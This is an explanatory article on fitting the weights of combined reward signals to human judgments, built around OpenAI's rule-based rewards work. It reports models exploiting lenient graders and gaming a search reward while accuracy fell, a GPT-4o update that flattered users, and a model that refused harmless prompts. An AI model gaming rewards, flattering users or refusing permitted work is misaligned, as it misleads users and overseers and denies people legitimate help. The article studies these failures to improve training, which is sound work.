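# Fitting the Weights of a Combined Reward to a Small Set of Human Judgments

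## What it means to combine reward signals with weights

A combined reward is a number that scores a language model's response by adding up several automatic measurements of it, each multiplied by a weight. Developers train language models to write responses that score high, so the weights affect how the finished model behaves. Developers can pick the weights using their own judgment, or they can ask a few trusted people which responses are better and use regression to compute the weights that make the scores agree best with those people's answers. Careful human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, and fitting a dozen weights takes far fewer of them than training a neural network with billions of parameters. But the regression will also fit the chance patterns that any small set of judgments contains.

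### Rewards and signals

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a thermostat that starts out switching the heater on and off at random. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise, and over many attempts it learns to heat a cold room and leave a warm one alone. With a language model, the prompt takes the place of the temperature, the whole response counts as one action, and the reward usually comes once, at the end. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a faulty ChatGPT update, describes the same loop, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the developer rates them with reward signals, and an update to the model makes the higher-rated ones more likely.

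Developers can't measure the quality of an answer directly, the way a thermometer measures temperature, so they use signals. A signal is a number that a computer can calculate from the prompt and the response, and that tracks some part of what people want.

The simplest signal is a rule check written in ordinary code. OpenAI's *Graders*, a documentation page for a feature the company is retiring, describes a string check that returns 1 when a response matches a reference text and 0 otherwise. A classifier is a trained model that estimates how likely a text is to belong to some category, such as disallowed content. It measures only that likelihood, so a dull answer and a brilliant one can get the same score.

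A reward model is a neural network that scores how good a whole response is. Developers train it on comparisons, which are human judgments that one of two responses to the same prompt is better. Training pushes the preferred response's score above the other's. In the standard version that Lambert describes, training depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a score of 1.5 means little until it is compared with another response's score on the same prompt, such as 0.2.

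A grader is a general-purpose language model instructed to answer a question about a response, such as whether it contains an apology. The developer can use the probability that the grader answers "yes" as the signal. The developer can change what a grader measures by writing a new question, whereas a reward model needs new data and retraining.

One reward signal is seldom enough, because each misses some important differences between responses. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness could not distinguish a perfect refusal from a response full of disallowed content on requests that called for a refusal. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed training runs, describes the same problem in training a model that answers questions by searching. If one version searches and reads while another guesses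 from memory, but both get equally many answers right, a reward for correct answers scores them the same. Verma added signals for whether the answer was based on the retrieved text and for wasteful or malformed searches.

Another reason to combine signals is that one can make another harder to exploit. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains models to predict how a software environment will respond to an agent's actions. Its reward combines a grader's ratings on five dimensions with a rule check, weighted nine to one. It includes the rule check because a model in training can learn to exploit a lenient grader. Combined rewards are also used in production. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), the reward in GPT-5's safety training penalised unsafe output in proportion to its severity and gave credit for helpfulness.

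### The weighted sum

Write s₁, s₂ and so on for the signals and w₁, w₂ and so on for their weights. The total reward is

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

A positive weight rewards whatever the signal measures, and a negative weight penalises it. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, so only the ratios between weights affect it. Practitioners commonly fix one weight at 1 and adjust the others relative to it.

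Suppose a user asks for something dangerous and the model could write either a polite refusal or a harmful answer. The signals are a helpfulness reward model, with weight 1, and a disallowed-content classifier. The reward model scores the harmful answer higher than the refusal because it does what the user asked. A second prompt is an innocent question about the history of poisoning, and the classifier raises a partial false alarm on a good answer to it. The numbers are invented.

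| Prompt | Response | Reward model | Classifier | Total at weight −1 | Total at weight −2 | Total at weight −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Polite refusal | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Dangerous | Harmful answer | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.55 | −0.40 | −1.35 |
| Innocent | Good answer | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Innocent | Needless refusal | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

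With a weight of −1 on the classifier, the harmful answer scores higher than the refusal, 0.55 to 0.18, and training would push the model towards it. Changing only the weight, to −3, reverses the order, with the harmful answer at −1.35 and the refusal at 0.14. But −3 also makes the needless refusal score higher than the good history answer. The refusal scores higher on the dangerous prompt when the weight is below about −1.4, and the good answer scores higher on the innocent one when the weight is above about −2.4. Each comparison rules out some weights, and those that remain, between about −2.4 and −1.4, agree with the human judgments. Fitting applies this procedure to more signals and more comparisons, where people also contradict one another and usually no weights agree with every judgment.

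A signal's influence on the combined reward depends on both its weight and how far the signal moves. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measured this for graders that score a response against a list of criteria. They define a criterion's reward gain as the average score of responses that truly satisfy it minus the average score of those that do not. The criterion's effect on the total is its weight times its gain. With a small open model as the grader, the gains averaged about 22 points with a standard deviation of about 9. Under equal weights, a criterion with a gain one standard deviation above the average affected the total roughly two and a half times as much as one with a gain the same distance below it.

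Rescaling every criterion so that all the gains match can make the total less accurate. When Fan and colleagues did this, using the true labels to set the scales, the share of response groups that the total ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. This is partly because the grader is often unsure about criteria with small gains, and dividing by a small number magnifies the noise along with the signal. Equal weights on a common scale are the natural baseline for any fitted weights, but the choice of scale already gives some signals more influence than others.

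Adding a signal also changes how much the existing ones count, even if their weights stay the same. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and withdrew it within days. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited the flattery.

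### Three ways of choosing the weights

Setting weights by hand needs no labels and is easy to explain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rubrics as Rewards*, where they trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. For each prompt, a stronger language model wrote a rubric, a checklist of seven or eight criteria on average, and tagged each criterion by importance. The researchers gave each tag a weight: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall (a mistake the response should avoid). A grader decided whether the response met each criterion, and the reward was the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria.

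One of their medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. Its rubric has two Essential criteria, three Important, one Optional and one Pitfall, for a total weight of 5.3. A response that never recommends a safe dose misses an Essential criterion and scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. A response that gives the dose but omits the steps of the calculation (Important) and a remark on what one lab value indicates (Optional) also scores 0.81. Few doctors would consider those omissions equally serious, but they lower the score equally because the Important and Optional weights, 0.7 and 0.3, happen to add up to the Essential weight of 1.0.

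The evidence that hand-set weights help is thin. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance tags, their model scored 38.8% on a benchmark of medical conversations, against 37.2% with the tags. Keeping only the Essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so the choice of criteria mattered more than their weights in that experiment. Fan and colleagues compared a benchmark's official importance weights with equal weights in ten settings, combining two graders with five ways of processing their scores. The official weights ranked fewer groups correctly in four settings and made no difference in two.

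A developer can also avoid explicit weights by showing a grader the whole rubric, tags included, and asking for one score from 1 to 10. This did best overall in *Rubrics as Rewards*, where Gunjal and colleagues remark that fixed weighted sums "can be brittle". Their main reported gain, up to 31% on the medical benchmark, is over a grader that had no rubric, not over the hand-weighted sum. The method needs a capable grader, and nobody can read or adjust the trade-offs that grader makes. Mu and colleagues report that language models classify more accurately when the question is narrow, such as whether a text contains an apology, than when they must rate a response against a long policy. A checklist of seven or eight items written for one prompt is much less for a grader to handle than a content policy, which may be why the two groups preferred different designs.

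Fitting the weights to judgments needs labelled data, but it has the better record against equal weights. Fan and colleagues trained a small network on labelled examples to set the weight of each criterion. The learned weights beat equal weights in nine of ten settings, by 0.4 to 5.2 percentage points, and lost by 0.2 points in the tenth. Most of the gains were under two points, and the largest came where the grader's scores had been reduced to yes or no. Fan and colleagues warn that learned weights are prone to overfitting.

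Overfitting means that the weights match chance features of the labelled examples and do worse on new ones. This happens easily with few labels. With ten signals and eight comparisons, for example, some set of weights will usually reproduce all eight judgments, even if the judgments were random. A developer with a gold set, a small collection of examples labelled by people whose judgment the developer trusts, therefore keeps some of it as a held-out set, which is used only to test the fitted weights. When labels are too scarce to set many aside, the developer can get more use from them through cross-validation, which means dividing the examples into several parts, fitting the weights on all but one, testing them on the part left out, and repeating until every part has been used as the test.

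Fitted weights also reflect the preferences of whoever supplied the judgments, which can be a language model instead of a person. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) had a language model rank responses according to written principles, then used regression to find the weights that best predicted those rankings from scores on a long list of behaviours. The same model produced the scores and was the one being trained. The method works just as well with human rankings, but when the rankings come from the model being trained, the weights can only recover what that model already prefers.

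Better weights may not fix a combined reward if adding the signals is the wrong way to combine them. In Verma's search project, each of the five signals added to the reward separately, so the model could earn reward for tidy, well-sourced searching without answering correctly. Between steps 500 and 1,000 of training, the reward climbed to about 0.50 while accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma concludes that retuning the weights would only have created a different loophole, and that the other signals should count only when the answer is right. That is a reasonable reading of one run, though Verma did not test weights fitted to human judgments.

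### Two jobs for human labels

Developers can use people's labels to check that each signal is accurate or to decide how much it should count, and the two uses require asking people different questions. To check a grader that looks for apologies, a person marks which responses contain one, and the developer compares those marks with the grader's answers. For graders that give a score, OpenAI recommends having human experts rank several answers and verifying that the grader's scores produce the same ranking. To set the weights, a person has to compare whole responses, because the weights determine what to give up when no response is good in every way.

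Comparisons between responses and labels for each criterion cannot replace each other. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a comparison does not show which criteria either response met, so it is a poor tool for finding a faulty signal. Labels for each criterion do show this, and adding up the criteria each response met produces a comparison. But that sum uses weights somebody has already chosen, and the labels alone do not settle whether an accurate but curt response is better than a friendly but slightly wrong one.

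A good fit also cannot make up for a bad signal. Suppose the classifier in the example above had missed the harmful answer and scored it 0.05 instead of 0.95. The refusal would then win only with a weight below about −43, and at that weight a harmless answer with a classifier score of 0.1 would lose more than four points. A regression can give less weight to such a classifier and rely on other signals, if any of them detect the harm. Mu and colleagues used 518 responses that researchers had labelled by hand to tune the graders, and a separate set of machine-written comparisons to fit the weights.

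## How OpenAI fitted its rule-based rewards

OpenAI first added rule-based signals to a reward model's score when training GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) calls the tool a rule-based reward model, but it was GPT-4 itself, prompted to grade each response with a multiple-choice rubric. The options included a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content and a safe answer. The model being trained earned extra reward for refusing requests known to be harmful and for answering requests known to be safe. The report says only that OpenAI computed the weights "to overcome undesired preferences of the RM" (the reward model).

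The 2024 paper by Mu and colleagues explains how to do that computation. OpenAI had used rule-based rewards in safety training since the GPT-4 launch, according to *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the announcement that accompanied the paper. The paper's experiments use a simplified policy covering only a few kinds of harm, so the numbers below are for research models, not ChatGPT.

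The researchers wanted to stop buying new human labels every time the safety policy changed. They also had trouble getting annotators to apply the policy as intended. When annotators ranked responses to people talking about self-harm, some favoured responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country. Correcting a preference like that usually means relabelling the data or collecting more.

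### From a policy to yes-or-no statements

Mu and colleagues start from two written documents. A content policy sorts requests into categories within four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. A behaviour policy then assigns each category one of three response types:

- A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A request for malware gets one.
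- A soft refusal also declines, but with an apology that acknowledges the user's emotional state. A request for methods of self-harm gets one.
- Complying means answering in full. The policy requires this for ordinary requests and for many that merely touch on a harmful subject, such as classifying a hateful sentence or summarising a historical event.

A human annotator might be told to give a short, clean refusal 7 points, take off a point for each flaw, such as a judgmental tone, and give 1 point to any response containing disallowed content. The researchers broke such instructions into 21 propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about the response, such as "contains a short apology", "uses insulting language" and "provides a complete and accurate response to the request".

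A proposition can count for or against a response, depending on the response type. For example, encouraging the user to seek professional help is required in a soft refusal but undesired in a hard one. Written rules group combinations of propositions into five classes, which are the same for every response type: ideal, acceptable with stylistic flaws, unacceptable, illogical, and disallowed. An ideal hard refusal apologises, states that the model can't comply, adds nothing else, and has none of the undesired traits.

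Each signal is the probability a grader gives to "yes" for one proposition. The grader reads the conversation together with an instruction that explains the policy and gives a few examples. The researchers used a grader trained to be helpful but not on safety, because it was more precise at spotting disallowed content.

The researchers also calculate a signal for each of the five classes. They multiply the probabilities of the propositions that define the class, then rescale the five products so that they add up to 1. Suppose the grader gives a probability of 0.95 to the apology, 0.98 to the statement of inability and 0.90 to the absence of extra content. The product for the ideal class is then about 0.84, and any suspected flaws would lower it further.

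The class signals let a weighted sum reward a response for meeting several conditions together. If every proposition only adds or subtracts its own amount, a response can make up for a missing apology by scoring well elsewhere. A class signal is a product, so it is high only when all its parts are high. The reward in Verma's search project had no term like this.

| | Hard refusal | Soft refusal | Comply |
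|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition signals | 15 | 18 | 13 |
| Class signals | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total signals to weight | 20 | 23 | 18 |
| Human-labelled responses in the gold set | 132 | 118 | 268 |
| Prompts for fitting the weights | 2,537 | 479 | 2,855 |
| Further prompts for testing the weights | 422 | 83 | 375 |

The total reward is the helpfulness reward model's score, whose weight stays at 1, plus the weighted sum of these signals. The fit therefore determines how much the rules count relative to the existing reward model, which was trained on comparisons that involved no unsafe requests.

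Each response type has its own list of signals, so the weights for a dangerous request can differ from the weights for an innocent one. In these experiments, automatic labels determined which type of response each prompt called for. People agreed with the label on 96% of the prompts labelled for soft refusal, 90% of those labelled for hard refusal and 85% of those labelled for compliance. On the rest, training applied rules that a human labeller would have considered wrong for the prompt.

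### What the 518 human labels were for

The paper's abstract says the method needs only a small amount of human data, and the announcement describes weights "learned from a small dataset of prompts with known ideal response type". Both statements are true, but they refer to different data, so readers can easily conclude, mistakenly, that OpenAI fitted its weights to 518 human judgments.

The 518 labelled responses are the gold set. Researchers on the team read each one and marked which propositions were true of it. They then ran the grader over the gold set, used the marks to find its mistakes, rewrote its instructions and ran it again. They did not compare the responses with one another or fit any weights to the gold set. The notes to the released data, OpenAI's *Safety RBR Gold Dataset and Weight Fitting Code* (2024), list the human-labelled set and the data for weight fitting separately.

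The researchers fitted the weights to roughly 27,000 machine-written responses, four for each of about 6,700 prompts. For a prompt that called for a hard refusal, they specified one ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen flaws, and one response containing the disallowed content. They had a helpful-only model write each one, used the graders and other automatic filters to check that it had the intended traits, and tried again if it did not. They then ranked the responses by rule, with the ideal refusal first, the flawed refusals next, and the disallowed content last, so nobody had to read the four responses and choose the best.

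OpenAI in effect solved for weights that enforce a decision people had already written down, rather than learning the weights by observing what people choose. Human judgment enters through the policy, the proposition labels and the comparisons used to train the helpfulness reward model. The fit adds information about how often that reward model prefers the wrong response and by how much, and therefore how large a correction the rules need.

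The fit is also somewhat circular, because the graders help decide which synthetic responses enter the data set and then supply the signals that the regression uses to reproduce the ranking. A response that the graders grade incorrectly is more likely to be thrown out before the fit than to show up as an error in it. A low error on this data shows that the weights can enforce the rules on responses the graders grade correctly, but not that people would agree with the rules.

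Lilian Weng, one of the paper's authors, argued that the method differs less from human labelling than it seems to. She told VentureBeat (*AI models rank their own safety in OpenAI's new alignment research*) that asking people which response is safer gives poor data because they disagree about what "safe" means, so "you narrow down your instructions" until they are the same rules a model would get. The hotline example supports her. For a refusal policy this detailed, an annotator who disagrees with the rules is mostly a source of error. Her argument is weaker when the people writing the policy don't know what they want until they see the responses side by side, as with most questions about how much one quality should count against another.

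Mu and colleagues note that the developers of Sparrow, an earlier system, also broke good behaviour into rules, but collected more than 14,000 human-annotated conversations to train a second reward model that detected violations. Sparrow's developers did not fit a model to make the combined reward rank responses correctly.

### The hinge loss

To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues minimise a hinge loss, a measure of how far the total reward is from ranking each pair of responses correctly with room to spare. If response a should beat response b, the loss for that pair is

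max(0, 1 + R(b) − R(a))

The loss is zero when a's total reward exceeds b's by at least 1, which is called the margin. Otherwise, the loss grows in proportion to the shortfall. Fitting minimises the average loss over all pairs.

Take the dangerous prompt from the previous section. The polite refusal scores 0.2 on the reward model and 0.02 on the disallowed-content classifier, and the harmful answer scores 1.5 and 0.95. With a weight w on the classifier, the loss is

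max(0, 1 + (1.5 + 0.95w) − (0.2 + 0.02w)) = max(0, 2.3 + 0.93w)

At w = −1 the harmful answer still scores higher, and the loss is 1.37. At w = −2 the refusal scores higher by 0.56, but this is less than the margin, so a loss of 0.44 remains. The loss reaches zero at about w = −2.47 and stays there for stronger penalties.

This explains how the method can keep the rules from drowning out everything else. OpenAI writes that it optimises the strength of the rule-based part to enforce safety preferences without changing the final score more than necessary, so that the reward model can still guide matters such as writing style. With a hinge loss, a pair that the reward already ranks correctly by a full point has no effect on the weights. (Under the logistic loss, which a later section covers, every pair keeps pushing a little.)

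The margin can also cause problems. For the innocent question about the history of poisoning, the good answer scored 1.0 and 0.40, and the needless refusal scored 0.1 and 0.02. The loss for this pair is max(0, 0.1 − 0.38w), which increases as the penalty gets stronger.

| Classifier weight | Loss on dangerous prompt | Loss on innocent prompt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.37 | 0.48 | 1.85 |
| −2 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 1.30 |
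| −2.47 | 0.00 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| −3 | 0.00 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

The sum is smallest at a weight of about −2.47, where the needless refusal scores slightly higher than the good answer (0.05 to 0.01). Any weight between about −2.4 and −1.4 would have ranked both pairs correctly. Minimizing the hinge loss gives a weight outside that range because the loss penalizes any lead smaller than a full point in the dangerous comparison, and the rewards in this example differ by only about a point to begin with. With a margin of 0.1, every weight between about −2.1 and −1.5 gives zero loss on both prompts. A suitable margin therefore depends on the scale of the rewards, and developers should check how widely their own reward model's scores spread before copying OpenAI's value of 1.

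OpenAI's design would also ease this conflict by using different weights for the two prompts, but only if the automatic labels had sorted the prompts correctly.

### Running the fit

Fitting the weights, of which there are about 20, takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. By contrast, Mu and colleagues estimate that training even an 8-billion-parameter model through all the stages of the method could take 80 days on one A100 graphics processor. They fitted the weights with Adam, a standard algorithm that repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. They ran it for 1,000 steps, by which time the loss had stopped falling. They set the learning rate, which controls the size of the steps, to 0.01, and found that nearby values made little difference.

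They also used weight decay, a form of regularisation that pulls every weight towards zero. They set it to 0.05, choosing the largest value that did not raise the error rate on the test set. This sensibly keeps the correction as small as it can be without losing accuracy. But because they used the test set to choose the value, the error they report on it is not quite a measurement on untouched data. The bias is probably small with one setting to choose and 880 test prompts, but the same practice could make the reported error seriously misleading with only 50 human-labelled test examples.

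Before any compute-intensive training, the researchers checked the result by measuring its error rate, the share of comparisons involving an ideal response in which a non-ideal response ranked higher. The error rate depended heavily on the grader, for which they tried four sizes of model. The largest was comparable in size to GPT-4, and the others were trained with about 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.001% as much computing power.

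| Grader size | Mean accuracy on propositions | Reward errors, hard refusal | Reward errors, soft refusal | Reward errors, comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.8% | 5.2% | 23.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 68.1% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 74.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Large | 93.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The medium grader got a quarter of the propositions wrong, but the fitted reward put the wrong response first in only about 1% of the soft-refusal comparisons. A regression can do this by giving more weight to the informative signals. It can even use a grader that is reliably wrong, by giving it a weight of the opposite sign. The medium grader was right only 29% of the time about whether a response stated an inability to comply, while the small one was right 94% of the time. Average accuracy doesn't show these differences, so anyone building such a system should check each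 signal separately.

The accuracy figures were measured on the same gold set used to tune the instructions, so they may be somewhat too high. Even the large grader was right only 83% of the time about whether a response complied fully, compared with 99.6% of the time about threatening language.

The researchers fitted the weights on every training prompt they had, but suspected that they needed far fewer. When they varied the number, about 300 prompts per category was enough for a low error rate. With four responses per prompt, that is still 1,200 responses and around 1,500 comparisons for each set of about 20 weights. Unlike human judgments, the rules are always consistent, so the figure is a poor guide to how many human comparisons the same fit would need.

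OpenAI released the fitting code and the gold set under a licence that allows free reuse, along with some example synthetic data and reward model scores. It did not release the code for training the models. By default, the fitting code holds out a random 5% of comparisons, not of prompts. The responses in a held-out comparison will usually also appear in the fitted ones, so this is a weaker test than one on new prompts.

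### How the trained models behaved

Ranking stored responses well matters only if training against the reward produces a better model. Mu and colleagues compared three large models. The first was trained only on helpfulness data. The second was also trained on human safety data, for which experienced annotators had rated four responses to each safety prompt on a scale from 1 to 7. The third was trained with the rule-based rewards.

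Researchers on the team then judged the models' responses without knowing which model had produced them. In the table, F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, which stays close to the lower one, so a model cannot score well by refusing everything.

| Training | Responses free of unsafe content | Safe prompts answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
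| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The lead over the model trained on human safety data is clear. That model was the safest of the three but refused about 15% of the safe prompts, including a question about how to steal a base in baseball. The lead over the helpfulness-only model is 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, so it could be chance. Only 70 of the prompts in this evaluation called for a hard refusal.

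A larger test on unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, shows a clearer difference between those two models. By the team's own graders, 69% of the helpfulness-only model's responses were free of unsafe content, compared with 96% for the model trained with rule-based rewards and nearly 100% for the one trained on human safety data. With Llama Guard 2, an outside classifier not used in the training, the figures were 86%, 95% and 99%. The order is the same, but the gain from rule-based rewards shrinks from 27 points to fewer than 10. Some of the larger gain may come from testing a model with the same kind of grader that was used to train it.

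The first human baseline, a model trained on the human safety data, refused every safe prompt in the evaluation. Only a third of the examples for safe prompts included a refusal with a low rating, so the reward model had seen three times as many good refusals as bad ones and had learned to score refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The safety data also made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. The researchers repaired the baseline by replacing one response to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50, and the 91.7 in the table is the repaired version's score. Better instructions to the annotators might have produced a stronger baseline, but the researchers reply that such faults often appear only after training has finished, and that correcting a rule is much faster than collecting labels again.

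### Fitted weights against the alternatives

The experiments most relevant to the weights used medium-sized models. An appendix table gives their raw results, but the labels on its safety and over-refusal columns appear to be swapped, as they do in the conference version of the paper. As printed, the table shows that the model trained on human safety data refuses almost nothing and is often unsafe, which is the opposite of how the text describes it. The text also says that adding rule-based rewards to the human-trained reward model cut over-refusals by 16%, which matches the numbers only if the labels are switched. The table below switches them and omits two rows, for a reward model trained on outdated safety data, that match the text only with the labels as printed.

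| Medium-sized model | Responses free of unsafe content | Safe prompts answered | Ideal refusal style | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0.0% | 89.9 |
| Human safety data | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% | 85.7 |
| Human safety data cut to 518 responses | 94.9% | 71.5% | 1.2% | 81.5 |
| Rule-based rewards, fitted weights | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% | 94.1 |
| Rule-based rewards, hand-set weights, scale 1 | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% | 93.1 |
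| Rule-based rewards, hand-set weights, scale 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% | 92.9 |
| Human-trained reward model plus rule-based rewards | 96.2% | 91.7% | 83.5% | 93.9 |

For the hand-set versions, Mu and colleagues ignored the individual propositions and weighted the five classes: 1 for ideal, 1/3 for acceptable with style flaws, −1/3 for unacceptable and for illogical, and −1 for disallowed. They used these weights unchanged in one run and multiplied them by 10 in another.

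On F1, the fitted weights score only about one point higher than five round numbers set by hand, and each score has a standard error of 0.8 or 0.9. The larger differences are in the balance between safety and over-refusal, and above all in refusal style. At scale 1, an ideal refusal earns only two-thirds of a point more than a stylistically flawed one. The helpfulness reward model can easily outweigh that, so just 3% of refusals had the ideal form. At scale 10, the gap is 6.7 points and the style is mostly right, but the model refuses more safe prompts. The fit found a workable strength without a training run for every guess, which is useful but more modest than discovering how much each of 20 signals should count.

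Mu and colleagues used the run with 518 human-rated responses to test what the same amount of human data could do without the rules. They describe it as slightly worse on both measures than the fitted rule-based rewards and the full human data. However, their table shows that it matched the rule-based model on safety but answered only 71.5% of safe prompts, against the rule-based model's 93.7%. It also almost never refused in the ideal style. They suggest that so few examples could not teach a reward model which prompts to refuse.

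They caution that this is only a rough comparison, because different people labelled the two sets. Another difference is that the 518 ratings were used to train a reward model. Nobody tried using a few hundred human comparisons to fit the weights on the graders' signals, though that is the option a developer with a small gold set and a working set of graders would most want to know about. The experiment shows that a few hundred labels are too few for a neural network to learn a refusal policy, but not whether they are enough to fit 20 weights.

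Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model to imitate the ideal synthetic refusals. After imitation alone, 56% of its refusals had the ideal style. That share fell to 0% after reinforcement learning with the helpfulness reward model alone, but rose to 77% when the reward also included the rules. Dropping the helpfulness score on safety prompts and using only the rules there slightly increased over-refusal.

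The mix of prompts also affected the results. Raising the share of prompts that called for a hard refusal made the models safer but also more likely to refuse safe requests. The style of soft refusals was poor until the researchers raised the ratio of soft-refusal prompts to safe prompts from about 1:4 to about 1:1. A weight sets how much a behaviour is rewarded, but the model also needs enough prompts that call for that behaviour. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, make a related distinction for rubrics. They use the human-set weights for evaluation but direct training towards the criteria the model can currently learn from.

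### Where the method stops working

This method suits refusals unusually well because it is possible to check whether a response apologises, and a company can decide by policy that it should. Mu and colleagues say that rules would be harder to write for something like a good essay. They suggest using rules to enforce what is easy to check, such as avoiding slang, and a reward model trained on human comparisons to judge the rest. Much of the approach would then depend on human preference data again.

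The method also shifts supervision from people to language models, whose own biases may affect every grade they give. The gold set is the main protection against this, but it checks only what the propositions cover. If the policy omits a problem, such as the hotline number that is useless abroad, even a perfectly accurate grader will not detect it.

Later work tied the weights of safety rules more closely to people's choices. Li, Chen and colleagues found that rules whose ratings have higher entropy, meaning they are less predictable, tend to be worse at picking out the response people preferred, so their method gives such rules less weight. They used human preferences to check the rules, which OpenAI did not do when it fitted its weights.

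## Choosing the signals and collecting the human judgments

OpenAI took its signals from a written policy and its rankings from rules. A developer who wants the weights to follow people's actual choices must choose which signals to include in the regression and which responses people will judge. Mistakes at this stage are hard to repair later, because no fitting method can recover a trade-off that is absent from the labelled examples.

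### What makes a signal usable

A comparison depends only on how two responses to the same prompt differ. If a signal is 0.7 for both, it adds the same amount to both totals and its weight cancels out. A usable signal therefore has to vary among the responses people will compare, not just from one prompt to another.

Many automatically written criteria fail this test. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of real user chats in Brazilian Portuguese, started with 12,920 criteria for judging answers and filtered out 4,512 (34.9%). The filters removed criteria that all 16 tested models passed or all failed, criteria whose verdict changed across three runs of the grader, and criteria that the two best models failed and the worst one passed.

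A signal that hardly varies on ordinary responses can still be essential. For example, a disallowed-content classifier gives a score near zero to almost everything a well-behaved model writes, and matters only for the rare response that contains disallowed content. Before dropping such a signal, the developer should test it on the kind of response it is meant to catch, and may need to have a model write some.

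The developer should also know whether a higher value of each signal indicates a better or a worse response. A regression can estimate the sign of a signal's weight from plenty of labels, but can easily get it wrong with few. For example, a grader that picks the better response 55% of the time will get fewer than half of 50 labelled comparisons right about one time in five, and the fit would then tend to give it a negative weight. A developer who knows the direction in advance can prevent this by constraining the sign of the weight.

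Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, check the direction of each criterion without human labels. They discard any criterion that favours a weak model's answers over a strong model's. *Rubricon* (2026), another method for writing criteria, also removes those that weak or evasive responses can satisfy, such as "Makes no false statements", which a response that states nothing would meet.

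The choice of signals can matter much more than the weights. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o pick the better of two answers on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs. It was right 55.6% of the time with no criteria, but only 42.9% of the time with criteria a model had written from the prompt alone. They then wrote criteria after looking at sample responses, split any criterion that more than two of the eight samples met, and removed misdirected and overlapping ones. With the new criteria weighted equally, accuracy rose to 70.0%. Better weights added 3.3 points, or about a dozen of the 350 pairs. On a larger set of 10,200 human comparisons, the same change of weights added 2.5 points.

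### Duplicated signals

Suppose two graders both check for an apology and always give the same score, s. Their contribution to the total is w₁s + w₂s = (w₁ + w₂)s, so the labels determine only the sum of the two weights. Weights of 1 and 1 fit exactly as well as 2 and 0, or 5 and −3.

Real duplicates usually differ slightly. If the second grader's score is s + e, where e is a small difference, the two graders together contribute (w₁ + w₂)s + w₂e. The fitted value of w₂ then depends entirely on e, which may be little more than noise. The resulting weights can seem fine on the labelled data and still cause problems in training, when the model produces responses that raise one score but not the other. In this invented example, the three sets of weights agree on the labelled comparison and disagree widely on a new one.

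| Weights | Reward gap when both scores differ by 0.5 | Reward gap when the first differs by 0.55 and the second by 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 2 and 0 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 5 and −3 | 1.00 | 2.15 |

Duplicate signals cause a different problem under equal weights, which count the same quality several times. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about longer working hours. One answer explains both the benefits and the drawbacks. The other is less informative but wins because three overlapping criteria each give it credit for making a recommendation.

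Their remedy is to have a language model compare the criteria two at a time and judge which is more important, with no human labels. The weights then come from a matrix of those judgments. But if the model rates three copies of one criterion and a fourth, distinct criterion as equally important, all four get the same weight, and the copies still hold three-quarters of the total. The method adjusts for importance but corrects for repetition only if the model happens to rate the copies lower.

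Shen and colleagues deal with overlap more directly. They derive an upper bound on the chance that a weighted sum picks the wrong response, which shrinks as this ratio grows:

(w·μ)² / (wᵀΣw)

Here μ lists how strongly each signal tends to favour the better response, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the signals' errors, which records how much they err together. The weights that maximise the ratio are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ. For two near-copies and one independent signal, all equally informative and equally noisy, the weights are about ½, ½ and 1, so the two copies together count as much as the independent signal. Estimating μ requires labels, which Shen and colleagues did not have, so they used equal weights multiplied by Σ^(−1/2). This gives the copies about 0.71 each, so together they still count 1.4 times as much as the independent signal.

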